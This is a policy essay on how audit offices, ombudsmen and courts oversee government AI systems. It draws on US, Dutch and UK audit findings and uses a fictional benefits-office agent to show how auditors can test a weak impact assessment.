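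Audit offices have strong rights to information but weak means of enforcing them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 18 months examining access to six agencies' systems by staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not respond to GAO's requests. GAO told Congress that it could not determine how much access the staff had. Any auditor in that position should report the missing evidence as a finding, because an agency's refusal to answer does not show that its safeguards worked.

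GAO cannot make agencies follow its advice either. Its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress consider directing the Defense Department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

An ombudsman usually starts from one person's complaint, and so can find harm that an audit of paperwork would miss. A court can go further and strike down the law behind a system. In 2020, a court in The Hague did this to the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. Campaign groups brought the case, so it did not depend on a claimant first proving a wrongful accusation.

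Stopping a system can also do harm. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) warns that such a withdrawal leaves civil servants with more manual work and fewer alerts about possible misuse. A regulator that orders a pause should ask how the agency will do the work in the meantime.

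### How many systems lack an assessment

The largest set of figures comes from the inventories that US agencies must publish. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of the government's data for 2025, counts 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact. Agencies reported that 37 of these had an established impact assessment and 91 had one in progress, and gave no answer for the other 317. Only 16 of the 445 had an established way for people to appeal.

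A blank does not prove that an agency skipped the work. The 445 include systems not yet in use, and agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026, two months before the safeguards became compulsory. But even among deployed high-impact uses, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

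Auditors who look inside an agency can learn more than an inventory shows. The inspector general for US tax administration examined five high-impact systems that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to help select its workload. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that predated the current rules. Four had no record of data-quality tests, although staff told the auditors they had checked the data. They may well have, but without a record nobody else can repeat or verify the checks. Five systems are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole agency, which listed 225 uses of AI.

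Some systems never appear in a public register. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active uses in June 2025 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Other omissions have no such reason. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, and its officials could not tell GAO (2026) why it had not published earlier ones. Its inspector general then found that the inventory omitted a pilot run with Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers argued that the pilot was not high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

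In the Netherlands, 70 government organisations told auditors about 433 AI systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and that only 5%, or about 22, were in the public register. Even if the 167 systems that were still experiments did not belong in the register, the 22 would be only about 8% of the rest. In August 2025, the Dutch cabinet accepted that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025).

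The UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which works from National Audit Office reports, found that departments had published only 33 records in the national register of algorithmic tools by January 2025.

### Waivers and labels

US agencies have rarely used their power to waive safeguards. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identifies one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department waived the tool's independent review, although it did not need a waiver because it had not classified the tool as high-impact.

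Far more systems fall outside the safeguards because of how agencies classify them. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. Brookings also matched entries between years and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label since 2024, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

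That reason can be correct, since the government changed the test between the two years, but it is hard to verify. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). For example, the fictional read-only agent's list of missing documents clearly feeds into a caseworker's decision, but the office could argue that the list is not the principal basis for it.

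An auditor should check the label before the assessment and keep copies of earlier versions. In July 2026, US Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had previously entered, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Anyone who saw only the new version would not know the earlier work existed.

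Van Noordt (2024), presenting the Dutch Court of Audit's results, quotes an organisation that had sorted its systems into "minimal" and "limited" risk before formally classifying them. The organisation said, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems". The auditors saw an incentive to choose the lower label, because a higher one brings more work.

### Reading a flawed assessment

Most of these counts show only that a document exists, regardless of its quality. GAO found in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, but according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the inventory included little detail on how immigration enforcement tools performed.

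The audit framework in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* is a starting point for judging quality. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. When the court applied it to nine government algorithms in 2022, six fell short of basic requirements. For an AI agent, auditors also need to check what the agent did and what its account allowed it to do.

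Suppose the fictional office has gone on to run the full agent, which requests documents and drafts letters. In March 2027, its project team writes this assessment to renew the approval:

> The agent helps caseworkers process income support claims. Testing on 600 cases in November found no issues, so the chance of serious error is negligible. A mass suspension of payments is very unlikely and scores 5 out of 25, which is low. Caseworkers check every letter. The supplier's January update was routine maintenance and needed no reassessment. The project team has considered the risks and approves continued use.

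The assessment reads smoothly, but every sentence has a fault.

| Claim | Fault | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| "supports caseworkers in processing" claims | The purpose is too vague for anyone to show a breach | The original approved-use statement, account settings and logs |
| "the chance of serious error is negligible" | The team treats a clean test as proof of almost no risk | The upper bound, which is still 1,000 cases a year |
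| "very unlikely" | The probability has no evidence behind it | The calculation, its range and who supplied each figure |
| "scores 5 out of 25, which is low" | The score conceals the size of the loss | Estimated losses in pounds and households |
| "Caseworkers check every letter" | Nobody has measured the safeguard | The staff rota, review times and results with planted faults |
| "routine maintenance" | The team ignored a reassessment trigger | Version numbers in the logs and the supplier's release notes |
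| "The project team … approves" | The team approved its own work | The signature and the written delegation of authority |

The auditor can start by comparing the original statement of approved use with the agent's logs and permissions. That statement excluded claimants with an open appeal and gave the agent no power to close cases. If the log shows that the agent opened 40 files with open appeals, the auditor should check the times, because some claimants may have appealed after the agent had finished. If the agent's account can close cases, the office has breached its own condition even if the agent has never closed one.

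An auditor can quickly test the claim about letters against the rota. If only two caseworkers check the 800 daily letters, they have at most 68 seconds for each, but a proper check takes three minutes.

Next, the auditor should rerun a random sample of the tests on the current model version. Suppose the auditor reruns 60 of the 600 cases and finds one serious fault. That would not discredit the November test, because even if the true failure rate were only 0.5%, 26% of such samples would contain at least one fault. Only about 0.3% would contain three or more, so finding that many would be strong evidence that the agent had become worse or that the team had missed or left out faults the first time. If the supplier has kept the old version available, running it on the same cases would help to show which.

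The approving officer should also be able to name a result that would have led to refusal and show a record of it dated before the test. This assessment sets no such limit, so the team could have called five faults, or 20, acceptable. The auditor can then ask to see a proposal that the office rejected or changed because of an assessment. If there is none, the office may have received only good proposals, but the auditor should examine the approved ones more closely.

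To check whether the triggers for reassessment work, the auditor should start with events, because the file of reassessments includes only the changes that somebody noticed. The logs might show three model versions since launch, and the login records might show a new team using the agent. The auditor should then check that each event on the office's trigger list led to a dated reassessment.

The agent's document requests can cause the payment software to suspend people's payments. This is the most serious fault, but it is missing from the table because the assessment doesn't mention it. An auditor could discover it by tracing 50 suspended payments back to their causes, even if the project team doesn't know about the connection.

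### Self-assessment or independent review

The team that runs a system usually wants to keep it. Segeren and colleagues describe a "double bind" in Dutch benefits agencies, which need algorithms for efficiency but must also protect citizens from them. A manager who has promised savings is badly placed to judge that conflict alone.

The best numerical evidence on self-rating comes from government IT in general. GAO assessed the risks of 53 large IT investments and compared its results with the agencies' own ratings. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that the two agreed in 27 cases, while GAO found more risk in 24 and less in only two. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would occur about five times in a million. It doesn't prove that officials deliberately understated the risks, since 21 of the 53 ratings were out of date and GAO may be overly cautious. But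 under either explanation, an agency's own rating is still a poor substitute for an independent assessment.

Agencies also lack people who can do the work. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the technical jobs that the US government has advertised since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI. Among fully deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the developer, 72% involved contractors, so a self-assessment may rely heavily on what the supplier told the agency.

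Outside reviewers have weaknesses too. They draw on the same small pool of experts, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They may not know how the office works in practice, including which shortcuts caseworkers take in a busy week. They can also be slow, and a supplier could replace the fictional agent's model several times during an audit as long as GAO's 18-month inquiry.

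An early warning from outside is also useless if nobody acts on it. Researchers warned the Dutch justice ministry in 2020 about the use of postcodes in OxRec, an algorithm the probation service used to predict reoffending. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the service stopped using its risk algorithms only after government inspectors found errors, the most serious of which led the service to underestimate the risk of reoffending.

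The fictional office can estimate when an independent review is worth the delay. If a review costs £10,000 and takes four weeks, delaying the full agent would lose about £231,000 of the £3 million it saves each year. The review would pay for itself within a year if it reduced the annual chance of the £100 million suspension from 1% to 0.76%. Delaying the read-only agent would lose about £138,000, while the expected loss from a mass suspension is only £50,000 a year. Even a review that eliminated that risk would take about three years to pay for itself, unless the office also put a value on the harm to households.

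These figures suggest that the project team should write the assessment, because it knows the work, and that someone who gains nothing from the launch should check the classification, choose which tests to rerun and see the raw results. That person should come from outside the agency if the system could stop thousands of payments. A colleague from another department may be enough for a read-only tool, and the review can then run alongside the trial to save time.

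The UK is also debating who should supervise AI. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI update, published a week earlier, listed no bill on the most advanced AI, and the UK still relies on its existing sector regulators. A benefits office answers to one body for personal data, another for discrimination, the National Audit Office for spending and an ombudsman for complaints, but none of them is responsible for testing the model behind the office's AI agent.

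A single regulator could hire specialists once and put the same questions to a supplier that serves many departments. But it would know less about benefits than the bodies that already deal with them, and the Dutch experience suggests that a coordinator without its own powers would add little. UK bodies can already obtain an agency's assessment, so Parliament would fill a larger gap by giving one of them, or a new regulator, the power to demand tests and records from the model's supplier.
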